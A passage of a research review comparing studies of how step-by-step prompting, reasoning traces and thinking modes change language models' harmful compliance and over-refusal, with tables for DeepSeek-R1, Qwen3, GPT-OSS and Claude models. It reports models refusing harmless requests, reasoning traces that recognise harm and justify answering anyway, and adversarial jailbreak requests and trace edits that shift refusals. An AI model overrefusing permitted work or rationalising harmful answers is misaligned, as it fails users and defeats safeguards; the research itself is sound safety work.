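A third study, *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a clear benefit. It tested five released chat models with two prompts, one telling them to reason about the request step by step before answering and the other telling them to answer directly. The step-by-step prompt raised every model's compliance with XSTest's harmless questions, by between 6 and 16 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma model gained the most, rising from 52% to 68%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 0% and 2%.

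| Study | Where the instruction stood | Models | Who judged harmful answers | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues | Start of the answer | Three GPT-3 models | The researchers | Up by 1, 4 and 53 points |
| Banerjee and colleagues, text answers | Before the question | Four open models from 2023 | GPT-4 | Between −9 and +12 points on average |
| *Refuse without Refusal* | Before the question | Four base models, newly trained | Llama-3.3-70B | Between −3 and +2 points |
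| Si and colleagues | In instructions given with the question | Five released chat models | Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | Between −1 and +1 points |

Several differences could explain why results on harmless questions improved in one study but not the other. Si and colleagues asked the model to reflect on the request itself, which makes it more likely to consider what the user means, while "Let's think step by step" doesn't specify what to think about. Their prompts also contrasted more strongly, because the direct prompt discouraged reasoning, whereas the baseline in *Refuse without Refusal* added no instruction. The released chat models had also been trained on far more than 1,280 examples, so they were probably better at following an instruction to reflect.

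Three groups of researchers tested Llama-2-7B-chat. Qi and colleagues had shown that its refusals depend heavily on the first few words of the answer. Yet with the instruction in the prompt, its harmful compliance rose only from 0% to 1% in Si's test, and its harmful text answers became less common in Banerjee's. This is what one would expect if the position of the phrase caused much of the harm in 2022. Llama-2-13b's 6-point rise, though far smaller than 53 points, shows that position can't be the whole explanation.

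The effect of an answer's opening words can also depend on small details, such as a paragraph break. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B, a base model without safety training, on XSTest, starting its answers with short cues. When the cue was "Okay", the model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of the unsafe requests. Adding a paragraph break before "Okay" reduced this to 0.2%, and the model then refused about as selectively as the versions of Olmo trained for chat and reasoning. Both cues made its output more like a reasoning trace, so text that resembles reasoning can come with either a high or a low rate of harmful responses. A result from one exact wording may therefore not carry over to another.

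The two studies also judged answers differently. Banerjee's study used GPT-4 to check for ethical concerns, while *Refuse without Refusal* used a Llama judge to decide whether the model had complied. A long answer that discusses a crime and then declines to help might count as harmful under the first test and safe under the second, so the studies' absolute rates are not comparable. The changes within each study are easier to compare, as long as the "step by step" prompt doesn't itself make answers longer or more discursive.

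### Stronger models and adversarial requests

These studies all used fairly small or old models and mostly plain requests. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompts on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Its harmful requests came from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial requests that also includes harmless ones for measuring over-refusal.

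The plain step-by-step prompt was not among the three prompts with the lowest harmful compliance for any of the four models. For Claude Sonnet 4, the direct prompt ranked third, with 10% compliance, so the step-by-step prompt did no better than asking directly. For the other three models, neither prompt made the top three, so the ranking doesn't show which of the two was safer. Gemini did best with a prompt that combined reasoning with five worked examples, complying with 9% of harmful requests and refusing 19% of harmless ones. But the examples came from the same collection as the test questions and showed the model what kind of request to refuse, so the gain can't be credited to reasoning alone.

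An earlier comparison, *SG-Bench* (2024), found that step-by-step prompting generally made models less safe on discrimination tasks, in which a model judges or selects an answer instead of writing one freely. As in the GPT-3 stereotype tests, the content of the reasoning is a more likely cause than the position of the phrase.

### Results by kind of harm

Few studies break down the effect of a step-by-step prompt by type of harm. Most of the results come from TechHazardQA and NicheHazardQA, which show no stable pattern. Averaged over the four models, harmful text answers on TechHazardQA rose most on social media, by 9 points, and fell most on cybersecurity, by 3. But one model accounts for most of each average. Harmful answers rose by 27 points for Mistral-7B on social media and fell by 30 for Llama-2-7b on cybersecurity, where they rose for the other three models. No topic showed a change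 in the same direction for all four models.

More balanced sets of requests exist, but they are small. Li and colleagues used 200 harmful prompts from 14 categories and tested some of their models with and without reasoning. Each category has only about 14 prompts, so a single changed response moves its rate by about 7 points. TechHazardQA has enough questions per topic to avoid this problem, but it covers only technological subjects, and its creators tested only models from 2023. It remains unknown whether a step-by-step prompt affects current models' responses to requests about weapons differently from their responses to requests about fraud or harassment.

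## DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning removed, shortened or lengthened

A model may not follow a prompt to reason step by step, but with a reasoning model, researchers can change the reasoning trace directly. In February 2025, Jiang and colleagues did this with DeepSeek's R1 models by removing the trace, cutting it to one sentence or forcing it to continue. All three changes produced safer responses than the normal trace did.

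### The models, requests and traces

The full R1 has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, named by size from R1-1.5B to R1-70B, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the full model's output. R1-70B started from a finished chat model and the other five from base models. Jiang and colleagues tested all seven with their normal reasoning traces but changed the traces of only the six smaller ones, so the main experiment doesn't include the full R1.

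The harmful requests came from two datasets. StrongReject contains 310 plain requests for content that developers' policies prohibit. The other 250, from WildJailbreak, are adversarial requests that language models wrote using tactics from real conversations. Llama Guard, which had matched human labels better than three alternatives in a preliminary test, judged the responses.

The researchers created the empty trace by marking it as finished before the model had written anything. For the one-sentence trace, they inserted a remark in the model's voice that it could answer without thinking much. To lengthen a trace, they deleted the model's end-of-reasoning signal, sometimes adding the word "Wait", so that the model continued. They repeated this until the model had produced the signal ten times or had written 10,000 tokens.

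The table shows the percentage of responses that the judge labelled safe, with the traces in order of length.

| Requests | Model | Empty | One sentence | Default | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | R1-1.5B | 95.2 | 71.2 | 19.2 | 31.0 |
| StrongReject | R1-7B | 99.7 | 94.2 | 36.4 | 42.2 |
| StrongReject | R1-8B | 99.7 | 98.1 | 46.6 | 61.3 |
| StrongReject | R1-14B | 99.7 | 99.4 | 42.8 | 73.2 |
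| StrongReject | R1-32B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 50.5 | 76.4 |
| StrongReject | R1-70B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 55.3 | 86.9 |
| WildJailbreak | R1-8B | 96.8 | 70.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| WildJailbreak | R1-70B | 98.8 | 94.8 | 67.2 | 73.6 |

### Safer with less reasoning and with more

All six models had their lowest safety scores with the default trace, on both sets of requests. Removing the reasoning and forcing the models to reason for longer both raised the scores, which suggests that reasoning does not simply make these models safer or less safe.

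An empty trace improved safety more, and more consistently, than an extended one. It added 44 to 76 points on StrongReject and 32 to 48 on WildJailbreak. Extending the trace added 6 to 32 points on StrongReject, mostly in the larger models, but only 2 to 12 on WildJailbreak, where four of the six models gained less than 4 points. Four points is ten of 250 responses, so some of those gains may be due to chance. The StrongReject results held up when the researchers sampled five responses to each of 60 requests. R1-70B gave five safe responses to 33% of the requests by default, 68% with an extended trace and 100% with an empty one.

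Jiang and colleagues suggest that removing the reasoning trace and extending it improve safety for different reasons. They think a model without a trace relies on an instinct for safety, because it cannot write an unsafe plan and then follow it. A longer trace may give the model more chances to notice what is wrong. In their example, R1-8B first considers how to meet a request for weapon recipes, but decides to refuse after several forced continuations.

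Each explanation is plausible, but together they could fit almost any result. They don't predict how much reasoning it takes before the effect turns from bad to good, and the second rests on a hypothesis and one printed example. Recognising that a request is harmful also may not be enough to prevent an unsafe answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined unsafe answers to WildJailbreak requests and found that 93.7% of the full R1's failures followed a reasoning trace that identified the request as harmful and then gave reasons to answer it anyway.

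Jiang and colleagues also observed that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. A model that complies has more to write than one that refuses, so this difference doesn't show that long reasoning is dangerous. When the researchers lengthened the reasoning traces, safety improved.

### Unsafe traces with safe answers

Part of the safety gain from an empty trace comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues judged the trace and the answer together, so removing the trace also removes some of the text that could be judged harmful. Scoring both makes sense for R1, because users can read the trace and could take harmful instructions from it even if the answer is a refusal.

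The researchers judged the reasoning trace and the final answer separately for all seven models. On StrongReject, both were safe in 41.1% of responses, and another 22.4% had an unsafe trace but a safe answer, so the answer was safe in 63.5% of responses. Removing the trace would therefore have raised the share of safe responses by about 22 points even if every answer had stayed the same.

The actual rise was much larger. An empty trace raised the average StrongReject score across the six smaller models from 42% to 99%, so the scoring could explain roughly two-fifths of the rise. On WildJailbreak, 8.1% of responses had an unsafe trace and a safe answer, and the average score rose by 41 points, so the scoring could explain about a fifth. These estimates are rough because the breakdown includes the full R1 and the empty-trace results do not.

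Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) repeated the empty-trace test in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, using GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was a refusal. By this measure, R1-70B refused 89.2% of StrongReject requests with its normal trace and 99.2% with an empty one, a gain of 10 points instead of 44. So most of what had looked unsafe in R1-70B's responses to plain requests was probably in the trace rather than in its answers.

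On adversarial requests, the answers themselves changed a great deal. R1-70B's refusal rate on WildJailbreak rose from 28.3% to 89.1%, and that of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, rose from 10.7% to 59.7%. (These rates are not comparable with Jiang and colleagues' scores, since a harmless reply that isn't a refusal counts as safe in one study and as a failure to refuse in the other.)

### What an empty trace costs

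In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested empty and one-sentence traces on five R1 models, as alternatives to their own method, which starts the trace with a phrase about safety. They too found large safety gains. With an empty trace, the harmfulness score on 60 StrongReject requests fell from 51.9 to 2.3 for R1-1.5B and from 19.8 to 0 for R1-32B. But the models became much worse at hard problems. The table shows their average accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of mathematics and science questions.

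| Model | Normal trace | Empty trace | One-sentence trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 52.2 | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| R1-7B | 65.3 | 47.3 | 40.8 |
| R1-8B | 62.7 | 57.2 | 36.6 |
| R1-14B | 75.6 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| R1-32B | 74.9 | 55.2 | 49.9 |

Emptying the reasoning trace lowered R1-14B's accuracy from 70% to 13% on the hardest set, which came from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. An operator could avoid this loss by emptying the trace only for suspicious requests, but would then need some other way to recognise them.

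An empty trace lowered R1-8B's score by only 5.5 points and hardly changed its average running time on the three sets, which went from 3,087 to 3,023 seconds. R1-7B's average running time fell from 1,529 to 464 seconds. The most likely explanation is that R1-8B moved its reasoning into the answer. An empty trace therefore doesn't guarantee a direct answer, although R1-8B may behave differently when the request is harmful.

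Jiang and colleagues scored only harmful requests, so they did not measure over-refusal. The R1 models still solved many mathematics problems with an empty trace, so they were not refusing everything, but they may have refused harmless questions that sound dangerous.

In *ThinkSafe* (2026), Qwen3 models trained to refuse harmful requests directly also refused 35% of XSTest's harmless questions at 14 billion weights and 39% at 32 billion. That training changes a model far more than an empty trace does, so these figures may not apply to R1. But without a similar test on R1, nobody can tell how much of its 99.7% comes from better judgement and how much from a general readiness to refuse.

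### Length, wording or format

The three manipulations change more than the amount of reasoning. The sentence in the one-sentence trace hardly counts as reasoning, yet it undid much of the gain from an empty trace in the smaller models, lowering R1-1.5B's StrongReject score from 95.2% to 71.2% and R1-8B's WildJailbreak score from 96.8% to 70.8%. The sentence contained nothing harmful, but it assumed that the model would answer. A sentence of the same length without that assumption might have lowered the scores less, but Jiang and colleagues did not test one.

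Zhao and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of length. They replaced each trace with a summary written by GPT-4o. On WildJailbreak, R1-70B refused 28.3% of requests with the full trace, 31.0% with the summary and 89.1% with no trace. Shortening the reasoning while keeping its main points barely changed the refusal rate, which suggests that the content of the reasoning, rather than its length, made the model refuse less. The result was less clear on StrongReject. OpenThinker-32B, a Qwen chat model that another team had trained on R1's reasoning, refused 46.0% of requests with the full trace, 65.0% with the summary and 88.5% with no trace.

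The empty trace format may itself affect refusals. With an empty trace, R1-70B refused 89.1% of the WildJailbreak requests, but the Llama chat model it came from refused only 19.5%, so the empty trace did more than restore the older model's refusal rate. Perhaps R1-70B's training included many examples in which an empty trace preceded a refusal, and it learned to refuse after one. None of these studies tests this explanation, but it would help explain why OpenThinker-32B and two similar models refused only 9% to 14% of the WildJailbreak requests even with an empty trace.

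Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning traces in finer steps in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They tested models from the R1, Qwen3 and Phi families on SORRY-Bench with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut traces off at the limit and added "Wait" when a model was about to stop early. Refusal rates stayed nearly flat when they judged only the answers, with Qwen3-8B refusing about 70% of requests at every length. But safety fell by 20% to 40% as the traces grew when they judged only the traces.

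Some fall in the safety of the traces is to be expected, because a longer text has more places for harmful content to appear. If each token introduces such content with a probability of at least *p*, then a trace of *L* tokens contains some with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

With an invented *p* of 0.0001, this is about 10% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for 10,000. (A model that has firmly decided to refuse may have a *p* close to zero, in which case length matters little.)

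By this reasoning, extending the trace should have lowered Jiang and colleagues' joint score, but the score rose. The extra reasoning may have improved the models' decisions, or Llama Guard may have become more lenient when a long trace ended in repeated refusals. The seven models' default scores on StrongReject average 48%, but the trace and answer were both safe in only 41% of responses, so the judge may sometimes have passed a response despite an unsafe trace. Wu and colleagues' flat results for answers are a reason to doubt that longer reasoning makes models safer in general, but they don't count against the gain from an empty trace, because the shortest limit tested still allowed 100 tokens.

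That gain was smaller in a more recent test. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used adversarial requests on open models that reason about images as well as text. On average, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 44.0% to 31.1% with an empty trace and 31.8% with a one-sentence trace. Accuracy on visual mathematics problems also fell, from 63.5% to 54.4% with an empty trace and 53.0% with a one-sentence trace. The test was strict, since one harmful response in three counted as a failure. But it also covered the trace, so removing the trace should have automatically reduced the harmful rate, as it did for R1. Adding "Wait, think again" did not make the reasoning safe, which is further evidence against a general benefit from extending it.

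### The separate effect of training

Jiang and colleagues also compared R1-70B with its parent, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The comparison reflects DeepSeek's further training as well as the reasoning. GPT-4o judged 350 pairs of responses and found Llama's safer in 45.7% and R1-70B's safer in 32.3%. R1-70B was at a disadvantage if GPT-4o saw its trace as well as its answer, since Llama writes no trace. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) likewise reports more safety weaknesses in the full-size R1 than in DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning.

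Zhao and colleagues tested the reasoning models with and without a trace, and also tested the original chat models, so the two effects can be estimated separately. The table shows the percentage of StrongReject requests refused.

| Reasoning model | Original chat model | After training, empty trace | After training, normal trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2 | 79.8 | 37.3 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0 | 88.5 | 46.0 |
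| s1.1-32B | 95.0 | 64.8 | 49.4 |
| R1-70B | 95.6 | 99.2 | 89.2 |

OpenThinker-32B lost about 6 points through training and another 43 when it wrote a trace. s1.1-32B lost more through training (30 points, although its developers used only 1,000 examples) than from writing a trace (15 points). R1-70B refused slightly more often than its parent when the trace was empty and slightly less often when it reasoned. On WildJailbreak, it refused more often than its parent even with its normal trace (28.3% against 19.5%), so the training did not make it less cautious with every kind of request.

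This way of dividing the loss assumes that an empty trace only removes the reasoning. R1-70B's results on adversarial requests make that doubtful, at least for the R1 models. The problem is smaller in models with a thinking switch, because an empty trace is normal for them.

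## Open-weight models with thinking switched on and off

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with thinking on and off while keeping everything else the same. Ri and colleagues did this with four models in June 2026. They used both harmful and harmless requests, so their test can show whether thinking helps a model tell the two apart.

### Four models and two hard sets of requests

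The models come from four developers and have between 7 and about 20 billion weights. Ri and colleagues took 2,000 harmful adversarial requests from WildJailbreak and all 500 from FORTRESS, which experts wrote to cover threats to national security and public safety. The 2,885 harmless requests came from three collections designed to detect mistaken refusals.

They chose hard requests because current models already refuse most of the standard harmful ones, which leaves little room to see any effect. The table shows the four models' results with thinking on, in per cent. AdvBench and XSTest are the easier, older sets.

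| Model | Developer | Hard harmful requests fulfilled | Hard harmless requests refused | AdvBench requests fulfilled | XSTest harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 86.9 | 6.0 | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Allen Institute for AI | 70.6 | 21.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Microsoft | 47.3 | 38.5 | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 26.5 | 44.9 | 4.1 | 7.9 |

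On the hard sets, models that fulfilled more harmful requests refused fewer harmless ones, without exception. On AdvBench, three of the four models had almost identical results.

Four safety classifiers (WildGuard, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and GPT-OSS-Safeguard) labeled only the final answer in each response. A response counted as a refusal if at least three classifiers labeled it as one, so a tie counted as compliance. Because the labels did not cover the reasoning trace, removing the trace could not improve a model's score simply by removing harmful text, unlike in the first tests of the R1 models.

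Ri and colleagues turned thinking off by removing the whole reasoning trace. This is close to what Qwen3-8B's own thinking switch does, which also leaves an empty trace. The other three models have no off setting and may not have been trained on empty traces, so the Qwen3-8B result is the easiest of the four to interpret.

### What thinking changed

Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off, and counted the request as refused in a given mode if more than half of those responses were refusals. Thinking changed whether the request was refused for between 3% and 30% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful.

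Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning fulfilled more of both the harmful and the harmless requests when they reasoned. GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. No model refused more harmful requests while also fulfilling more harmless ones.

A majority rule can hide large changes. Suppose a model refuses a request 31 times out of 32 without thinking and 17 times with it. Its refusal rate has fallen from 97% to 53%, but the request still counts as refused in both modes. Ri and colleagues therefore also looked at the refusal rates themselves. If *q*<sub>on</sub> and *q*<sub>off</sub> are the refusal rates for one request, the improvement from thinking is

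Δ = *q*<sub>on</sub> − *q*<sub>off</sub> for a harmful request, and

Δ = *q*<sub>off</sub> − *q*<sub>on</sub> for a harmless one.

They first counted every request with a positive Δ as an improvement, however small, and then averaged Δ over all requests. The first count is very lenient. If a model refused a request exactly half the time in both modes, chance alone would produce a difference in about nine tests out of ten, equally often in either direction. Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception on these measures, but otherwise the pattern was the same as before.

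They also varied the amount of thinking by cutting each trace to a fraction of its natural length and then making the model answer. As its traces got longer, GPT-OSS-20B fulfilled fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones. The other models tended to comply more with both kinds of request. These trends make it less likely that the on/off difference is only a reaction to the odd format of an empty trace, since such a reaction should mostly disappear once the trace contains some text.

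Ri and colleagues found that forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little. Jiang and colleagues found large gains from longer traces in the R1 models, but the results are closer than they first appear, because those gains were on plain requests and most of Ri and colleagues' harmful requests were adversarial.

### Moving along a trade-off and improving it

Imagine a model that gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those that reach a cut-off. It receives five harmful requests, which it scores 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and five harmless ones, which it scores 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6. (The numbers are invented.)

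| What the model does | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses at 5 or above | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses at 7 or above | 2 | 0 |
| Refuses at 3 or above | 0 | 2 |
| Refuses at 5 or above, after correcting two scores | 0 | 0 |

Moving the cut-off only trades one kind of error for the other, because one harmless request scores higher than two of the harmful ones. In the last row, the model identifies the harmful request it scored 3 as disguised and raises its score to 6. It also identifies the harmless request it scored 6 as one that only sounds alarming and lowers its score to 2. With these new scores, the same cut-off produces no errors.

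Ri and colleagues' results look much more like a change of cut-off than like the last row, which is the outcome hoped for by people who expected reasoning to make models safer. The cut-off seems to have moved up in three models and down in GPT-OSS-20B. Nothing suggests that these models literally compute a score, and a model could change its cut-off and correct a few scores at the same time. But if corrections had been common, at least one model should have improved on both sets.

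Changing the refusal cut-off can still be worthwhile, depending on the use. The operator of a homework assistant might accept one more harmful answer in exchange for fifty fewer mistaken refusals, while an operator worried about weapons might not accept it even for five hundred fewer. So the finding doesn't mean that thinking is useless or harmful for safety in general.

Ri and colleagues also applied nine published safety methods to the four models. Some insert text into the trace while the model is reasoning, and others train the model further. None of the 36 combinations of method and model lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal. STAR-1, which trains a model on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised its over-refusal from 6.0% to 45.5%.

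An earlier test by Si and colleagues seems to contradict this, because an instruction to reflect on the request made models answer more harmless questions with almost no loss of safety. But the harmful requests in that test were easy to recognise. In terms of the example, they all scored 8 or 9, so raising the cut-off from 5 to 7 did not let any through. The trade-off between answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones shows up only when some harmful requests look innocent.

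### Qwen3 on adversarial and plain requests

Qwen3 has been tested with thinking on and off more than any other open model family, because its thinking switch makes such tests easy to run. Mao and colleagues tested three sizes in October 2025 on 2,000 adversarial requests from WildJailbreak, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Latif and colleagues tested smaller sizes in 2026 on 1,636 plain requests, most from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and the rest from SORRY-Bench. Their main judge was Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge labelled harmful.

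| Test | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, adversarial | Qwen3-8B | 35.4 | 41.4 | +6.0 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 32.3 | 35.6 | +3.3 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 30.9 | 41.5 | +10.6 |
| Latif and colleagues, plain | Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | +5.7 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | +2.5 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | +1.7 |

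All seven comparisons go in the same direction, but two of the rises are weak evidence on their own. With 2,000 requests in each mode, chance could produce a gap of about 3 points, and the 14B gap is only slightly larger. The 8B rise on plain requests is a net change of 28 requests out of 1,626, and Latif and colleagues report that it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.0535).

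The two tests show no clear relation between a model's size and the effect of thinking. Mao and colleagues observe that the effect does not shrink with scale, since the largest of their three models had the largest rise, but the middle one had the smallest. In the other test, the two smallest models had the largest rises.

It is tempting to conclude that thinking does more damage when a request is disguised. Qwen3-8B's rise was 6.0 points on adversarial requests and 1.7 on plain ones. Li and colleagues also saw almost no change on 200 plain requests, where full compliance went from 24.5% to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 31.0% to 32.5% for Qwen3-32B. But these studies also used different judges, and the choice of judge matters a great deal here. Latif and colleagues ran two more judges on parts of their plain set:

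- Llama Guard 2, on the AILuminate requests, put Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe responses at 3.6% without thinking and 9.1% with it. This rise of 5.5 points is almost the same as the one Mao and colleagues found on adversarial requests with a later version of the same classifier.
- SORRY-Bench's own judge, on the SORRY-Bench requests, found a rise from 37.1% to 58.6%, or more than 21 points.

So the apparent difference between plain and adversarial requests could come largely from the use of different judges. A fair test would put both kinds of request to the same model and have the same judge score all the answers.

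Counting harmful text in the trace also enlarges the effect. When Latif and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either its trace or its answer was unsafe, the increase in Qwen3-8B's unsafe rate with thinking on went from 1.7 points to 5.2, and the increases at the other sizes grew to between 6 and 13 points. As with the R1 models, some of this growth is unavoidable, because a response without thinking has no trace to judge.

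The two studies of WildJailbreak report very different failure rates for Qwen3-8B with thinking on. Mao and colleagues labelled 41.4% of its answers harmful, while Ri and colleagues counted 85.7% as compliant. The most likely reason is that Ri and colleagues count a harmless reply, such as a tame version of a requested story, as compliance, while Mao and colleagues count it as safe.

Neither Mao and colleagues nor Latif and colleagues gave Qwen3 harmless requests in these tests. Ri and colleagues did so with Qwen3-8B, and found that with thinking on it complied more often with harmless requests as well as harmful ones. This suggests that thinking made the model more willing to answer in general, rather than worse at recognising harm.

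Mao and colleagues' reading of the traces is consistent with this. Most of the unsafe answers they examined followed a trace that had already identified the harm. In about 58% of these cases in Qwen3, the trace concluded that adding a warning would be enough, and in most of the rest it assumed an innocent explanation for the request, such as a student's curiosity. These percentages cover only responses with a trace, so they don't show how often the same model would have given the same answer and warning with thinking off.

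Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, tested attacks on the safeguards of nine models and found that they succeeded more often with thinking on in nearly every comparison. Qwen3 has a thinking switch, so Yang could compare the same model with thinking on and off. The R1 models have no such switch, so Yang compared them with separate chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The very large gaps between the R1 models and these chat models can't be attributed to thinking alone.

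All of the open models in these on/off tests date from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. Ri and colleagues examined one successor, Qwen3.5-9B, and found that its internal state separated refusals from compliance in the same way as the older models' did. This is a reason to expect similar behaviour, but they did not measure what happens when its thinking is turned off.

### Why GPT-OSS-20B may differ

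Ri and colleagues do not explain why thinking made GPT-OSS-20B more cautious and the other three models less cautious. One hypothesis is that OpenAI taught it to reason about safety rules, as it had taught o1. If so, its trace on an alarming request would mostly be about whether to help, which should produce more refusals, some of them mistaken. A model that learned to reason mainly on mathematics and code would be more likely to use its trace to work out how to do the task.

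The effect of trace length fits this hypothesis, since GPT-OSS-20B grew more cautious as it reasoned for longer. Its response to further training gives more mixed evidence:

| Further training of GPT-OSS-20B | Source of the example traces | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.5 | 44.9 |
| ThinkSafe | The model itself | 18.8 | 52.3 |
| SafeKey | Outside | 71.0 | 19.4 |
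| STAR-1 | Outside | 71.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-OSS-20B stayed cautious when Ri and colleagues trained it on its own traces (ThinkSafe), but lost most of its caution when they trained it on traces from elsewhere. This suggests that its caution depends on something particular about how it learned to reason, although ThinkSafe also adjusted far fewer weights than the other two methods, which may partly explain the difference. Reasoning about safety policies doesn't seem to be enough to make a model cautious. STAR-1's examples consist of such reasoning, yet training on them made GPT-OSS-20B much more permissive, even though it made Qwen3-8B less permissive.

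Another possible explanation is that GPT-OSS-20B learned to refuse only after reasoning, so an empty trace would remove the step that normally determines whether it refuses. Turning thinking on would then restore its normal caution rather than add to it. The *ShallowDefend* model is similar, because its safety training took effect mainly in its assessment of the request. But an unfamiliar empty trace can't fully explain the results, because Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning also have no off setting, and they became more compliant with thinking on.

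Not every generally cautious model responds to thinking this way. Thinking tended to make Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant, even though it refused 38.5% of the hard harmless requests, not far below GPT-OSS-20B's 44.9%.

The cause remains uncertain because GPT-OSS-20B is the only model on this side of the comparison, and it differs from the others in developer, size, training data and probably much else. Researchers could test the hypothesis by training one copy of a base model to reason about safety rules and another to reason only about mathematics, then running both with thinking on and off. If the hypothesis is right, thinking should make the first copy refuse more and the second refuse less.

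## Claude and GPT models with thinking switched on and off

In tests by Anthropic, which develops Claude, several Claude models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones when they reasoned first. None of the four open models that Ri and colleagues tested improved at both. Anthropic used many more requests than Ri and colleagues did, but its harmful requests were much easier to recognise. The Claude models gave harmful responses to fewer than 4% of them with thinking on or off.

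### Plain requests

The Claude models from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6 can run with thinking off, which Anthropic calls the default mode, or on, which it calls extended thinking. When Anthropic releases a major model, it publishes a system card, a report on capability and safety tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for four models in both modes.

Anthropic runs the standard test in seven languages, using about 6,000 handwritten prompts on 15 topics from its usage policy. Some prompts clearly violate the policy, and others are harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 gives the example of asking how to store ammunition at home. An automatic judge labels the responses. The table shows the results for the four newer models, in per cent.

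| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, default | The same, with thinking | Harmless requests refused, default | The same, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.53 | 99.74 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.57 | 99.82 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 97.37 | 98.53 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98.45 | 98.95 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

All four models responded harmlessly to more of the harmful requests when they reasoned first. The increases are small, but each is larger than the published margins of error, which range from 0.05 to 0.19 points. Refusals of harmless requests fell for Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 and hardly changed for Sonnet 4.5. They rose slightly for Opus 4.5, which seems to have become a little more cautious with both kinds of request.

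Earlier models show the same tendency on harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests from May 2025, thinking raised the share of harmless responses from 98.27% to 99.65% for Sonnet 3.7, from 98.59% to 99.40% for Sonnet 4 and from 97.92% to 98.94% for Opus 4. Anthropic later reported a rise from 98.45% to 99.06% for Opus 4.1. All eight Claude models covered here scored higher with thinking on.

Anthropic keeps changing the test, so figures are comparable only within the same card and can't show whether the effect has grown or shrunk over time. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 again alongside Opus 4.1, Opus 4 scored 96.88% without thinking and 97.67% with it, about a percentage point lower in each mode than in May.

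Anthropic found that when Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 still gave harmful responses, they mostly did so because they missed a subtle harmful purpose and gave well-meant help. Thinking might reduce these failures because a model that reasons first has a better chance of noticing such a purpose. Mao and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem in DeepSeek-R1, which usually identified the harm in its reasoning traces and then justified answering anyway. More reasoning could plausibly help a model notice harm, but it is much less likely to stop a model from justifying a harmful answer.

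Filters outside the model can hide part of the effect of thinking. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 with the extra safeguards it added at release, which focus on biological risks, thinking raised the share of harmless responses by 0.74 percentage points, compared with 1.02 without them. The safeguards blocked some of the harmful responses that thinking would have prevented.

### Disguised requests and elaborate excuses

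Recent models do so well on the standard test that Anthropic built a harder, experimental one. It used a model to write 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts in each of 14 policy areas, for a total of 140,000 English prompts. It reworded the harmful prompts to make their purpose less explicit, and added academic framing or long justifications to the harmless ones. One harmless prompt was a question about how unconscious bias forms and how researchers measure it. In the reworded version, a psychology student explains that they need this for a thesis chapter.

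| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, default | The same, with thinking | Harmless requests refused, default | The same, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.11 | 99.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.13 | 99.42 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.44 | 98.35 | 11.69 | 5.32 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.05 | 98.19 | 7.15 | 4.87 |

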